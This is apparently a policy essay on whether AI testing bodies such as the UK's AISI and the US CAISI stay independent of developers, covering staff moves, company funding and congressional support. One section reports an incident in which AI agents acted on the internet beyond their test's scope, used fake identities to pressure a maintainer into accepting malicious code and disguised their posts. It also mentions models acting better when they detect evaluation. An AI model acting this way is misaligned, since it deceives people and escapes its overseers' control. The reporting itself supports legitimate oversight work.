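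The method that exposed the false reports is also hard to apply to AI testing. Pollution is measured in standard units and has a legal limit, so investigators knew where to look for suspicious readings, and a second team could repeat the measurement at the same chimney. AI tests have no comparable legal limit, and a second tester would need the same version of the model with the same safeguards switched off.

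Still, testing bodies may offer a parallel to the Gujarat audit firms that worked under both systems. They examine some models that anyone can download, for which they need no permission, and others that they can test properly only with the developer's help. A tester that was consistently harsher about the downloadable models, after allowing for real differences between the two groups, would be behaving like those auditors. The comparison would need care, because the downloadable models that the American body has criticised include those of the Chinese company DeepSeek, and a harsh report on them might reflect national rivalry rather than the tester's not needing the developer's help.

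### AISI's unwelcome findings

AISI has made several findings that must have been unwelcome to developers. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that AISI staff had recently bypassed the safeguards on OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT and obtained hacking tips in about six hours. The testers passed such results to the companies, so the finding was useful to OpenAI as well as embarrassing.

The report on Mythos 5 was more damaging. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a hacking challenge that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. On 28 July 2026 its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They found that AI agents had taken 19 unauthorised actions on the open internet across 10 of the runs. Agents running on Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

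In the worst case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and invented several identities to pressure one of them to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. A human reviewer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

AISI named both models and gave the figures for each. It published within about nine days of finding the problem, while its investigation continued. It also criticised its own testing. It had allowed open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against misuse for cyberattacks, as it normally did in such tests. It had no purpose-built system for monitoring the agents as they worked, and some of its instructions wrongly implied that they could solve the challenge only by going beyond its intended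 scope. These admissions made the developers look less culpable, but they also made AISI look careless, so they are hard to explain as a favour to Anthropic.

However, AISI would have struggled to keep this incident quiet, because GitHub, which hosted the project, knew about it, as did the reviewer and other people the agent had contacted. The finding was also alarming enough to be worth publishing even at considerable risk. This means b in the earlier calculation was very high, so the report shows little about how AISI handles moderately alarming findings that only it and the developer know about. AISI planned to have METR, an independent evaluation group, review the incident. This would resemble the repeat measurements in Gujarat, but it would cover one event that was already public rather than a random sample of AISI's work.

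AISI published another unflattering result on 1 December 2026, reporting that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a set-up error had given the models extra access at the start. OpenAI had already put both models in its "Critical" category for cyber risk, and AISI said the result supported that rating. AISI risked little by agreeing with the company, so the report is weak evidence of independence. A result like this may also help a developer commercially, because it shows how capable the models are.

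A finding that contradicted a developer's own account would be stronger evidence. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.1 had taken severely harmful actions in about 30% of simulated runs, compared with roughly 80% for Mythos 5, though it cautioned that the test did not predict real-world behaviour. This was an obvious claim for AISI to check, but AISI did not receive Mythos 5.1 in advance and so could not check it before launch. Withholding a model can protect a company's claims in this way even if the tester is entirely independent and the company has a good reason to refuse.

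By October, AISI and Anthropic had disagreed publicly at least once. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested but disagreed about why newer models had behaved better. One explanation was improved training. The other was that the models could tell they were being evaluated, in which case their good behaviour might not last outside the test. The first explanation is much more flattering to a developer. If AISI argued for the second, it was questioning a commercially valuable improvement in the products of a company whose cooperation it needed. That would be better evidence of independence than the December report.

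## Whether staff moves and company money change testers' judgement

AISI's testers may one day want to work for the companies whose claims they question. The New York Times reported in May 2026 that testers other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and that many testers have turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies. Some of the institute's staff came from technology companies, including OpenAI and Google, and others from British intelligence agencies and universities.

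### Who has moved

No one seems to have published a count of staff moves between the testing bodies and the developers, so the evidence consists of individual careers, mostly of senior people.

Elizabeth Kelly was the first director of the American body and reached the agreements that let it test OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release. She left in February 2025, shortly after President Trump took office, according to Insurance Journal (2025). She is now Anthropic's head of "beneficial deployments" (Concordia's *Elizabeth Kelly*). She made the same kind of agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, and there is no public sign that she had the later job in mind, although the sequence looks suspicious.

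Matt Clifford's move to Anthropic caused more trouble. In 2023 Clifford, a British entrepreneur, helped design the taskforce that became AISI, and he later served as vice-chair of its advisory board, according to TIME. *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests*, published by the UK government, still listed him as a board member in February 2025. He joined Anthropic at the start of September 2026 to manage its relations with governments outside North America. He planned to stay on as chair of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk science.

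Anthropic said that Clifford would stay out of any ARIA business involving the company, and that the agency and the business ministry had agreed to this arrangement (Figueiredo, 2026, *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict*). A House of Commons committee called it a "clear conflict of interest". Clifford gave up the ARIA chair five days after joining Anthropic, although a government department had already reviewed the overlap between the two roles and approved safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*). Those safeguards concerned ARIA, and none of the criticism was about AISI's test results.

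Rishi Sunak, AISI's founder, also works with Anthropic, according to an opinion piece in openDemocracy that attacked Clifford's move.

Technical leaders have taken other routes. Geoffrey Irving's *Why I joined AISI* recounts that he had led research teams at OpenAI and DeepMind. He became AISI's research director and then its chief scientist, and in 2026 he announced that he was leaving for family reasons to start a non-profit research organisation. Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer that September, citing personal circumstances. She became AISI's vice-chair and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

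AISI's recent directors did not come from developers either. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, was previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ (Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*). His successor, Henry de Zoete, is a long-serving government adviser who founded a start-up that helped households with their bills (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). Mitchell reported that the US Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead the American body, but selected someone else before he had completed the formalities of joining.

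Kelly and Clifford dealt mainly with policy and relations with companies, while Irving and Leung built up AISI's research. Developers may recruit testing bodies' policy and liaison staff more readily than their scientists, but four people are too few to show it. Less senior staff do most of the testing, and their job moves rarely make the news.

### What the rules prevent

Conflict-of-interest rules mainly limit what former officials may do in a new job, rather than stop them from taking it. *Slowing the Pentagon’s Revolving Door*, an anonymous paper in a student journal, describes the main American restrictions. Section 207 of the federal criminal code bars some former senior officials from lobbying their old offices for one or two years. The ban lasts for life on contracts they worked on "personally and substantially". A former head of the American testing body could still join a developer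 immediately, as long as someone else contacted the government.

Another federal law, the Procurement Integrity Act, comes closer to banning officials from taking the job. An official who chose a company for a contract worth more than $10 million may not accept pay from that company for a year. The law would hardly affect people who test AI models, because they award no such contracts.

In Britain, board members of public bodies must declare private interests, including those of close relatives, that could conflict with their duties. For up to two years after leaving, civil servants may need approval under the government's Business Appointment Rules before taking a new job.

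Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, declared his early investment in Anthropic and also sold his stake after joining the institute. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and was heading for a valuation of $900 billion by May 2026, so he may have given up a large gain. The sale removed his financial reason to favour the company. No rule can remove the influence of friendships, or of a tester's hopes of a job that nobody has yet offered.

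### Two opposite predictions

The usual worry about the revolving door is that officials go easy on companies that might hire them. A tester might understate a flaw, or let a developer delay bad news, to seem reasonable to a future employer.

But a developer may prefer to hire the tester who gave it the most trouble, because someone who finds a way past safeguards that the company's own engineers thought secure has shown the skill it needs. On this view, the prospect of a job in industry makes officials work harder and regulate more strictly, because being tough makes them more attractive to employers.

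Which prediction is right depends partly on what the employer is paying for. *Brass Parachutes*, an investigation by the Washington watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), cites a 2010 study of lobbyists who had once worked for a US senator. Their revenue fell by 24%, or about $177,000, when the senator left office. Clients had evidently been paying for the connection as well as the lobbyist's knowledge.

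Both incentives could operate within AISI. Developers receive its red team's findings, so they can see who is good at breaking safeguards. AISI's leaders have more say over what to publish and how to word it, and a company has less reason to reward toughness in those decisions. The leaders also have government contacts that a company might want to hire them for.

### Studies of officials who changed sides

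Toni Makkai and John Braithwaite's *In and Out of the Revolving Door* (1992) studied nursing-home inspectors in Australia. It separated three attitudes that people often lump together as capture: identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes that struggled to meet the standards, and not being tough. An inspector could have one of these without the others. The study found only limited support for the idea that past or hoped-for jobs in the industry explained these attitudes. However, it examined only attitudes, and inspectors may not recognise or admit their own leniency.

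In *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?* (2018), Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied examiners at the US patent office, who decide whether inventions deserve patents. Many examiners later go to work for firms that deal with the office. The study found that examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them, and that much of this leniency extended to other firms that might have hired them. The resulting patents also seemed to be of lower quality, since later patents cited them less.

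A high grant rate alone would not have shown favouritism, because the firm might simply have submitted better applications. Suppose, with invented figures, that an examiner approves 80% of a future employer's applications and 70% of everyone else's. Colleagues who never join that firm approve 77% of its applications and 70% of the rest. The examiner's apparent leniency is then

(80 − 70) − (77 − 70) = 3 percentage points

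The other seven points reflect the firm's stronger applications. Even the remaining three might have an innocent explanation, such as the examiner's special knowledge of the firm's technology.

In *Revolving Doors on Wall Street* (2016), Jess Cornaggia, Kimberly Cornaggia and Han Xia made a similar comparison for credit analysts who left rating agencies to work for companies they had rated. They compared the analysts' ratings with other agencies' ratings of the same companies. Before changing jobs, the analysts inflated their future employers' ratings. They did not inflate the ratings of other companies they covered, so it is unlikely that they were just generous by temperament.

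Lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American financial regulator, behaved differently. In *The Revolving Door and the SEC's Enforcement Outcomes* (2015), Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues traced the careers of 336 SEC lawyers who had worked on 284 civil cases about misleading company accounts between 1990 and 2007. The researchers judged how aggressively the SEC pursued each case by the damages recovered, whether criminal proceedings followed and whether the SEC named the chief executive as a defendant. The results mostly supported the second prediction, that ambitious lawyers pursue cases more aggressively to show what they can do.

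These results can be reconciled because the hiring firms have different interests. A patent or a good credit rating directly benefits the firm that receives it, whereas a law firm hiring from the SEC wants someone who can win cases and has usually lost nothing when that person was tough on a company. AI testing has elements of both. A developer benefits when a tester privately reports a jailbreak, but may lose customers if the tester publicly says its safeguards are poor. The studies therefore give more reason to worry about what testers publish than about how hard they look for flaws.

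The patent study would be hard to repeat at AISI. Patent examiners make many similar decisions alone, so researchers can compare one examiner with another. AISI tests a small number of models in teams, and a manager may change the wording of the final report. Even if a tester joined a developer after a lenient report, it would be hard to tell whether that tester was responsible for the leniency.

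### What the defence figures can show

Far more staff move between government and industry in defence. A 2006 survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found that 52 contractors employed 2,435 former senior and acquisition officials of the Pentagon, including generals, admirals, programme managers and contracting officers, as quoted by POGO. A 2021 report by the same office found about 1,700 former senior officials who had joined the arms industry within five years of leaving government, according to *Slowing the Pentagon’s Revolving Door*. The lower figure may not mean that the movement has slowed, because the counts may cover different companies and periods.

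In its own count for 2018, POGO found 645 instances in which the 20 largest contractors had hired former senior officials, officers, members of Congress or legislative staff as lobbyists, directors or executives. In nearly 90% of these, the person was a registered lobbyist. The number of people was smaller, because one lobbyist may work for several contractors. POGO thought it had missed many cases, since its public sources depend largely on what companies and individuals choose to report. The Pentagon has a database of its ethics advice to departing officials, but has never published it, and the Pentagon's own inspectors found the database incomplete.

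None of these figures shows that anyone made a biased decision. POGO wrote that the vast majority of the people it identified had broken no law or regulation. To show bias, one would need to know how many officials left in total, where the others went, and whether those who joined contractors had favoured those contractors more than their colleagues did in similar cases. Contractors may also hire officials who already shared their outlook, in which case the job did not change anyone's judgement.

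The case of Darleen Druyun is an example of stronger evidence. Druyun managed the air force's weapons purchases from 1993 to 2002 and worked on the plan to obtain refuelling aircraft from Boeing that Senator McCain later investigated. While helping Boeing win billions of dollars in business, she was negotiating jobs there for her son-in-law and then for herself. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the aircraft deal would have overcharged taxpayers by nearly $5.7 billion. Druyun pleaded guilty to conspiracy and was sentenced to nine months in prison. A later study for the Pentagon questioned eight more of her purchasing decisions.

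Investigators in that case could connect a job negotiation to a specific decision and estimate its cost. There is no public evidence of that kind about any AI tester. The known moves to Anthropic also did not prevent AISI from publishing its damaging report on Mythos 5 in August 2026. The report appeared only weeks before Clifford joined Anthropic, which left AISI out of testing the next version the week he started.

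### A small field

Strict limits on staff moves could leave the testers with too few people who understand what they are testing. Much of the knowledge needed to examine an advanced model comes from building one, and only a handful of companies do that. Defenders of the Pentagon's revolving door likewise argue that people who have worked for both the government and weapons contractors make the government more technically literate and better at noticing when a contractor is bluffing.

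The trade-off is sharper for AISI because it pays less than industry. A researcher who accepts £145,000 to do public work for two years already gives up a great deal. A ban on industry jobs for two years afterwards would roughly double their time away from industry pay, and the people with the best offers would lose most. A narrower rule might keep testers from working on reports about a company while they are discussing a job with it. Recruits would give up much less, and the rule would deal more directly with the behaviour that Cornaggia, Cornaggia and Xia found.

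Experience at a developer can also limit what a tester thinks is worth doing. When Irving left DeepMind, he assumed most of the safety research he valued belonged inside AI companies, because they had the models and the computing power. In *Reflections on AISI* he called this "a bad take" and blamed his "AI lab blinders". He now thinks shared culture and some groupthink confine companies' safety work to a fairly narrow range of strategies. His account supports Kwak's idea that people absorb the outlook of those around them, but also shows that working in government can change it.

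A government can reduce this dependence by paying for expertise elsewhere. AISI has done so since July 2025 through the Alignment Project, a fund for outside research on making AI systems behave as people intend, though developers pay for part of it.

### Company money

The fund began with £15 million and had grown to £27 million by February 2026. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million, about a fifth of the total, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. The government did not disclose how much Microsoft gave. Amazon's cloud business provided £5 million in computing credits (Tech.eu's *UK’s AISI launches coalition to protect against advanced AI* (2025)), and Anthropic promised computing resources without giving a figure, according to LatestLY. The other supporters include British, Canadian and Australian public bodies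 and several philanthropic funds.

OpenAI's $7.5 million gift equals about 8% of AISI's £66 million annual budget, so AISI could lose it and continue testing. The same gift would have equalled three-quarters of the American body's $10 million annual budget. A poorer tester would therefore find such an offer much harder to refuse.

The money goes to outside researchers, usually in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, and does not pay for AISI's tests of OpenAI's models. This differs in an important way from Gujarat, where polluting plants paid the auditors who measured their smoke. OpenAI said in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that its money would not influence the selection process and would only allow the fund to support more projects that had already passed expert review.

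The timing supports this for the first round. AISI received more than 800 applications and shortlisted 101. Expert reviewers and a moderation board then assessed the full proposals. AISI announced the 60 successful projects on the same day as OpenAI's contribution (AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*). But later applicants will know who the funders are and may avoid subjects they expect a developer to dislike.

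Developers also have a link to the fund through its advisory board, as one of the seven members works for Google DeepMind. Another member, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the first grants. AISI said that reviewers and a moderation board assessed the proposals, and did not mention any role for the advisory board. Even so, Bengio's links to both the fund and a grant winner show that conflicts of interest in a small field can involve non-profits as well as companies.

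Company money could influence AISI's priorities without changing any test results. Alignment research is useful to developers, who would otherwise have to pay for more of it themselves, and it rarely embarrasses them. The first grants went to fields such as mathematics, economics and cognitive science. If companies readily match public money for this research but offer nothing for unwelcome tests of their products, AISI's managers may find the research easier to expand. The risk is modest so far because AISI has substantial public funding. AISI had also set up the fund before OpenAI joined it.

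## Who would defend a testing body: Congress, industry and the public

CAISI has far less public money than AISI and no statute, so it needs political defenders more. The most likely defenders are the companies it tests, for reasons the American economist Mancur Olson set out in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965).

Olson disputed the common belief that people who share an interest will organise to pursue it. When a group wins a favour from government, every member benefits, including those who did nothing to help, so each does best by leaving the work to the others. Let V be the value of the favour to the whole group, F the fraction of it that one member receives, and C the cost of campaigning for it. A single member will pay for the whole campaign if

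F × V > C

Suppose a lenient rule is worth a total of $100 million to five developers, split equally, and a campaign for it costs $5 million. Each developer gains $20 million from the rule, so any one of them would profit even if it paid for the whole campaign. Suppose the rule also costs the public $500 million, spread evenly over 250 million adults. That is five times what the developers gain, but each adult loses only $2, so hardly anyone would spend an afternoon opposing the rule.

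Five companies can also watch one another and notice when one stops contributing. Large groups do organise, but Olson thought they usually had to offer members something outsiders couldn't get. Some trade unions could make membership a condition of the job, and medical associations gave doctors journals and help with malpractice suits. Someone who fears a dangerous AI model has no such reason to join a group that defends a testing body, because a good testing body protects people whether or not they join.

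### Four kinds of politics

By the 1970s the United States had environmental and consumer movements, though by Olson's reasoning alone it should have had almost none. The political scientist James Q. Wilson explained them in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) by asking who bears the costs of a policy as well as who gets the benefits.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits spread widely |
|---|---|---|
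| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: two organised sides fight | Entrepreneurial politics: somebody rouses the public against an industry |
| **Costs spread widely** | Client politics: the industry has the field largely to itself | Majoritarian politics: no group has a special reason to organise |

Capture is easiest in client politics. For decades a federal board protected U.S. airlines from new competitors, while passengers paid slightly more for each ticket and rarely knew why. Entrepreneurial politics needs a person who can use a scandal or disaster to get the public's attention, as Ralph Nader did with dangerous cars in the 1960s. Today's federal car safety agency grew out of that campaign. Its researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public, which ABC News contrasted with the testing of AI models.

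Wilson classified issues by the costs and benefits people perceive, so an issue can change type when the public learns something new. The type also depends on what the government proposes to do about AI testing. A compulsory test that could stop a release would put heavy costs on about five companies for everyone's benefit, so its politics would be entrepreneurial. A rule that helped one developer and hurt another would produce interest-group politics.

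CAISI's ordinary work, however, looks more like client politics. At $10 million a year, the centre costs each American about three cents. The public benefits if the tests prevent a disaster, but few people can see that benefit, whereas developers receive expert testing and reports of flaws in their models. Developers have by far the strongest reason to follow what the centre does, and they will be the only ones following it closely unless legislators or outside groups take an interest for reasons of their own.

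### What the committees have done

The legislators Adams described defended weapons partly because their voters built them. CAISSI gives legislators little of this incentive, because cutting it would close no factory and eliminate few jobs. If each job cost $200,000 a year including overheads, its whole budget would pay for 50 people.

Two sets of committees have the most say over the centre. The House Science Committee and the Senate Commerce Committee oversee its parent agency, NIST, and write the laws that govern it. The House and Senate appropriations committees decide how much money it gets. Congress can authorise a sum in law and never provide it, so support from the science and commerce committees does little for the centre unless the appropriations committees also back it.

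In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, that would authorise $20 million a year for the centre from 2027 to 2032, double its 2026 allocation. He called this "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, but withdrew the amendment, Roll Call reported. He also withdrew a proposal to lift a cap on the number of technical experts the centre could hire. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also wanted more than $20 million but did not want to put the bill at risk.

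The centre evidently had supporters on the committee. But if a weapons programme had been promised a fifth of what its sponsor thought necessary, contractors, suppliers and workers would probably have complained to their representatives within days. CAISI has no workforce or supply chain of that size to complain on its behalf.

Legislators paid more attention once the centre stopped publishing. Senator Budd's letter came in June, and in August Congress began asking why reports on the safety of certain AI systems had stopped, according to ABC News. These questions are evidence against an iron triangle, but they had achieved little by November, when the centre was still not publishing.

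Congress put more public pressure on the developers themselves. On 10 August dozens of members, led by Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, demanded information from OpenAI and Anthropic about recent security lapses. Both companies answered in part, and Casar replied on 2 September that neither had been open enough (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses*, 2026). Legislators could also ask a government tester for technical facts about a model, and if they did so regularly, CAISSI would have a stronger claim on their support.

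The centre's overseers will change in 2027. After Democrats did well in the November midterm elections, FedScoop's *House Democrats plot to make Trump’s science cuts ‘more difficult’* (2026) named Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, as the expected leader of the House Science Committee. A chair can call hearings and demand documents, and Lofgren may need to do both. In October she was still pressing the commerce and energy secretaries to answer earlier requests, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Those requests may not have concerned CAISSI, but the centre is part of the commerce secretary's department, which is hard to supervise when it doesn't answer. The committee also oversees nearly all federal research, and Lofgren said it had "a lot to cover" because of the administration's cuts to science, so a small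 testing centre may not be a high priority.

### Whether data centres could take the place of arms factories

Developers might still gain influence over legislators through the data centres where they train and run their models. A data centre brings construction work and tax revenue to a specific district, although it usually needs far fewer permanent staff than an aircraft plant.

An episode at the June committee meeting suggests that some legislators already want to protect these projects. One bill covered how NIST measures data centres' use of energy and water. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, wanted to add a study of data centres' effects on nearby communities, but said that the majority had threatened to withdraw the bill if the amendment came up. She did not offer it. Babin replied that he encouraged debate but that members should not assume the committee would consider every amendment.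 He may have been shielding the industry, or he may just have wanted to keep the bill uncontroversial.

By November, data centres looked more likely to lose politicians votes than to win them. Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, had $4.8 million of support from groups tied to the AI industry. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, who called her "Data Center Darline", won the election.

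Local votes tend to take place where opponents are already strong, so the ballot measures probably overstate hostility elsewhere. A district that has lived with a data centre for ten years and depends on its taxes might also come to defend it. But for now, data centres do not give legislators the dependable bloc of grateful voters that Adams found around defence plants.

### Campaign money on both sides

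Without factories, developers have had to rely more on money. Much of it goes through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with the candidates they support. Other groups spend on elections without naming their donors. AI developers and a few rich individuals connected with the industry gave these two kinds of group a combined total of more than $180 million before the midterms, according to the Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026).

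AI super PACs spent $79 million on races for 68 House and Senate seats. Adding this to the total that donors gave the groups could count the same dollar twice, once when it was given and again when it was spent. White's *Tech Influence Watch* reports a larger total of $526.6 million, which covers political contributions by the cryptocurrency industry as well as AI. Even the smallest of these totals is large compared with those of ordinary defence company PACs, such as Lockheed Martin's.

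The AI money comes mainly from two rival networks:

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Donors | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, $25 million each; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna | Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, $1 million; Anthropic has given millions to an associated non-profit |
| Aim | Light regulation and one national set of rules that overrides state laws | Stronger safeguards |
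| Alex Bores's campaign for Congress | Over $8.1 million against | About $15 million in support |

Neither company pays for campaign advertisements directly. OpenAI's *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* (2026) states that the company has given nothing to any super PAC and does not direct Leading the Future. It also states that the Brockmans donate in a personal capacity. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its gift could not be spent on elections. These distinctions matter legally, but a legislator who receives help from Leading the Future will probably remember where its donors work.

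The two networks fought hardest over Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. Sledge put their combined spending on the race at $21.3 million, slightly less than the total of the separate figures in the table. Leading the Future wanted Bores to lose, and he came second in the Democratic primary, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety.

After the primaries the networks became more cautious. By Sledge's count, only 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly on safe seats, and finished with just over $20 million in the bank. Campaign finance experts told Sledge that the industry had noticed how unpopular AI had become. Spending on safe seats could also be a way to win goodwill from people who are certain to be in Congress, which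 is closer to what Adams described. But legislators who are sure to win don't need the money, so it makes them less dependent than a factory does.

Most of the Republicans either network backed in the closest races lost. Those losses are weak evidence about the money's effect, since the Democrats had a good year. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, still said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

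The split between the networks weakens the case for an iron triangle. Defence contractors competed for individual contracts but could all support a larger Pentagon budget. The AI donors disagree about how strictly government should control the industry, and a legislator who loses one network's support may gain the other's. Wilson would have called this interest-group politics, in which neither side can settle matters quietly. However, the networks mainly disagree about regulation and state laws, and neither fought these races over CAISI's budget or its unpublished reports. One developer can therefore remain the testing body's most prominent supporter while developers fight publicly over the law.

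### OpenAI as its tester's advocate

In the first week of June 2026, Altman asked members of Congress to give the Commerce Department more money for AI testing and more scientists who understood cybersecurity, biological weapons and national security. He also asked them to reject any requirement that the government approve models before release, according to *Sam Altman tells Congress to fund AI testing* (Stanciuc, 2026). OpenAI published its proposal for a stronger CAISI the same week.

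OpenAI wanted Congress to give CAISI classified computers and the power to hire quickly, and to require developers to publish CAISI's findings and explain how they had responded. Its stated reason, in *Building A Stronger AI Safety Authority*, was that policymakers should not have to "make decisions in the dark". A company that feared scrutiny would be unlikely to ask for these changes, because if Congress had agreed, CAISI would have found more flaws and the public would have learned about more of them.

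The request also had advantages for OpenAI, because it supported one possible tester over another that might have burdened the company more. The White House had just put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks of advanced models, whereas OpenAI preferred civilian scientists at CAISI, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Dean Ball, a policy writer who had advised the Trump White House on AI, thought that mostly unclassified testing by a civilian agency was the way to keep testing from turning into a licensing system. The commentator thezvi, in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, quoted Ball with approval and added that an evaluation with a time limit and no power to block a release "actively helps frontier labs".

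It also wanted CAISI to work with the companies to develop methods for measuring recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI. The Institute for Security and Technology objected that the government could acquire the models, methods and staff it needed and do the work itself, though this would take longer. It warned that a body that keeps revising its own standards is always open to influence from "the most technically capable party before it". The institute proposed a formal process with public consultation and published reasons for each change. It also pointed out that OpenAI's definition of safety covered only the most severe risks. The definition left out fraud, discrimination and lost jobs, which bring everyday costs for a company that sells products.

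The request can be sincere despite these advantages, since a company can want both safety and a convenient regulator. It is more useful to ask whether the support would continue after a report that hurt the company. A patron, in Adams's sense, helps with the budget and expects consideration in return. OpenAI could show that it was not acting as a patron by continuing to ask for the money after CAISI had published something damaging about its models, but the halt in publication has prevented that test.

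OpenAI's position became stricter over the summer. By September it was asking Congress to pass mandatory national rules before adjourning, including testing protocols, incident reports and "pre-deployment evaluation gates" (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). It also endorsed a measure that would require outside reviews of AI models (CBS News, *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*). Lobbyists often support a mild law when a harsher one looks likely, and that month *OpenAI expands policy team amid legislative headwinds* (Curi, 2026) described bipartisan efforts across the country to regulate AI. The change may have been sincere, tactical or both, but it makes OpenAI's June proposal a poor guide to what the company would accept now.

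Developers also disagree about how much power a testing body should have. Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic suggested a system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed its tests. A testing body cannot fully satisfy both companies, but it could still come to depend on whichever defended it more reliably.

So far the support has not raised the centre's allocation, which was unchanged in November, five months after Altman's visit. Either OpenAI has less influence in Congress than critics of capture assume, or it did not press this request as hard as others. CAISI does not yet owe OpenAI much, so it has less reason to worry about offending the company than a testing body that owed OpenAI its survival.

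### Public worry and organised support

The public could in principle give CAISSI different defenders. AI was unpopular enough in autumn 2026 for candidates to use it against their opponents. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, a consumer group that also tracks campaign money, told Sledge that the companies had "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". Claypool also mentioned fears about jobs and human survival.

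But public worry about AI does not by itself create support for a particular testing body. People who tell pollsters that AI frightens them may never have heard of CAISI, and candidates who promise to be tough on AI companies may not promise to fund the centre.

The campaigns against data centres come closest to a popular movement, and Olson's reasoning helps to explain why. A new data centre burdens the people who live nearby, so each neighbour has a lot at stake and can easily find others in the same position. Almost nobody has that kind of local stake in whether a model can help make a weapon. The people who stopped a data centre in their county have shown that they can organise, but they would need a new reason to defend a distant testing laboratory.

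In November Public Citizen and other non-profit groups sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco under California's laws against unfair business practices, Claims Journal reported. They want to block further development of the most advanced models. The groups are organised and hostile to the developers, but they may not be the counterweight a testing body needs, because they want the companies to stop making the new models that CAISI exists to examine. Some of the centre's critics may also see government testing as a way to make dangerous products look acceptable.

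A few groups work on testing itself. Protect Democracy sued over the unpublished testing framework, and the Federation of American Scientists criticised the June order. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, published a detailed plan in August for federal oversight of advanced AI and complained that the administration was preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". These groups can write to legislators, brief reporters and sue. They resemble Heclo's issue networks, and they make it harder for officials and developers to settle everything privately.

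Supporters of AI safety have not shown that they can make a politician lose an election. The Bores race was their best opportunity, and their candidate lost to someone with similar views. They could compete there largely because the Public First network had about $15 million to spend. That money gives them some of the political strength that Olson would have expected them to lack, but Anthropic and its chief executive are among the network's backers. If CAISSI published a damaging report on one of Anthropic's models, the network best able to defend the testers would have to decide whether to side against its donors.

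## Whether legal independence protects a tester

A statute can give a tester a budget, a protected director and a duty to publish, so that it relies less on companies or politicians to defend it. CAISI has no such statute. Since 1983, the Pentagon has had a tester with many of these protections, which operates inside the alliance that Adams described.

### A tester inside Adams's triangle

The Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees tests of whether a weapon would be useful in combat. As POGO explains, this is different from checking that the weapon meets its technical specifications. A rifle can meet every specification and still jam when soldiers carry it through mud.

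Congress created the office after a series of scandals. A letter from members of the Armed Services committees, published by the Office of Sen. Elizabeth Warren (2026), mentions rifles that malfunctioned in Vietnam and test failures of the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun. Reformers blamed a conflict of interest. The managers of a weapons project worked in the same part of the Pentagon as the people who tested the weapon during development, and contractors did much of the testing themselves.

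The reformers' base was the Military Reform Caucus, which members of both parties formed in Congress in 1981. It began when Gary Hart, a Democratic senator, wrote a newspaper article on reforming the armed forces and William Whitehurst, a conservative Republican, was surprised to agree with it. By 1985 more than 90 legislators belonged. *The Politics of Military Reform*, by two serving officers (Chiarelli and Gagnon, 1985), traced the caucus's influence through more than 70 interviews. It found that the caucus regarded the testing office, which the Senate had approved by 91 votes to 5, as its first major success.

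The caucus favoured independent testing because it changed how the Pentagon made decisions and didn't single out any weapon. Legislators who could hardly vote to cancel a weapon made in their district could still vote for honest tests. The reformers hoped the results would help the defence secretary cancel bad weapons, so that Congress wouldn't have to.

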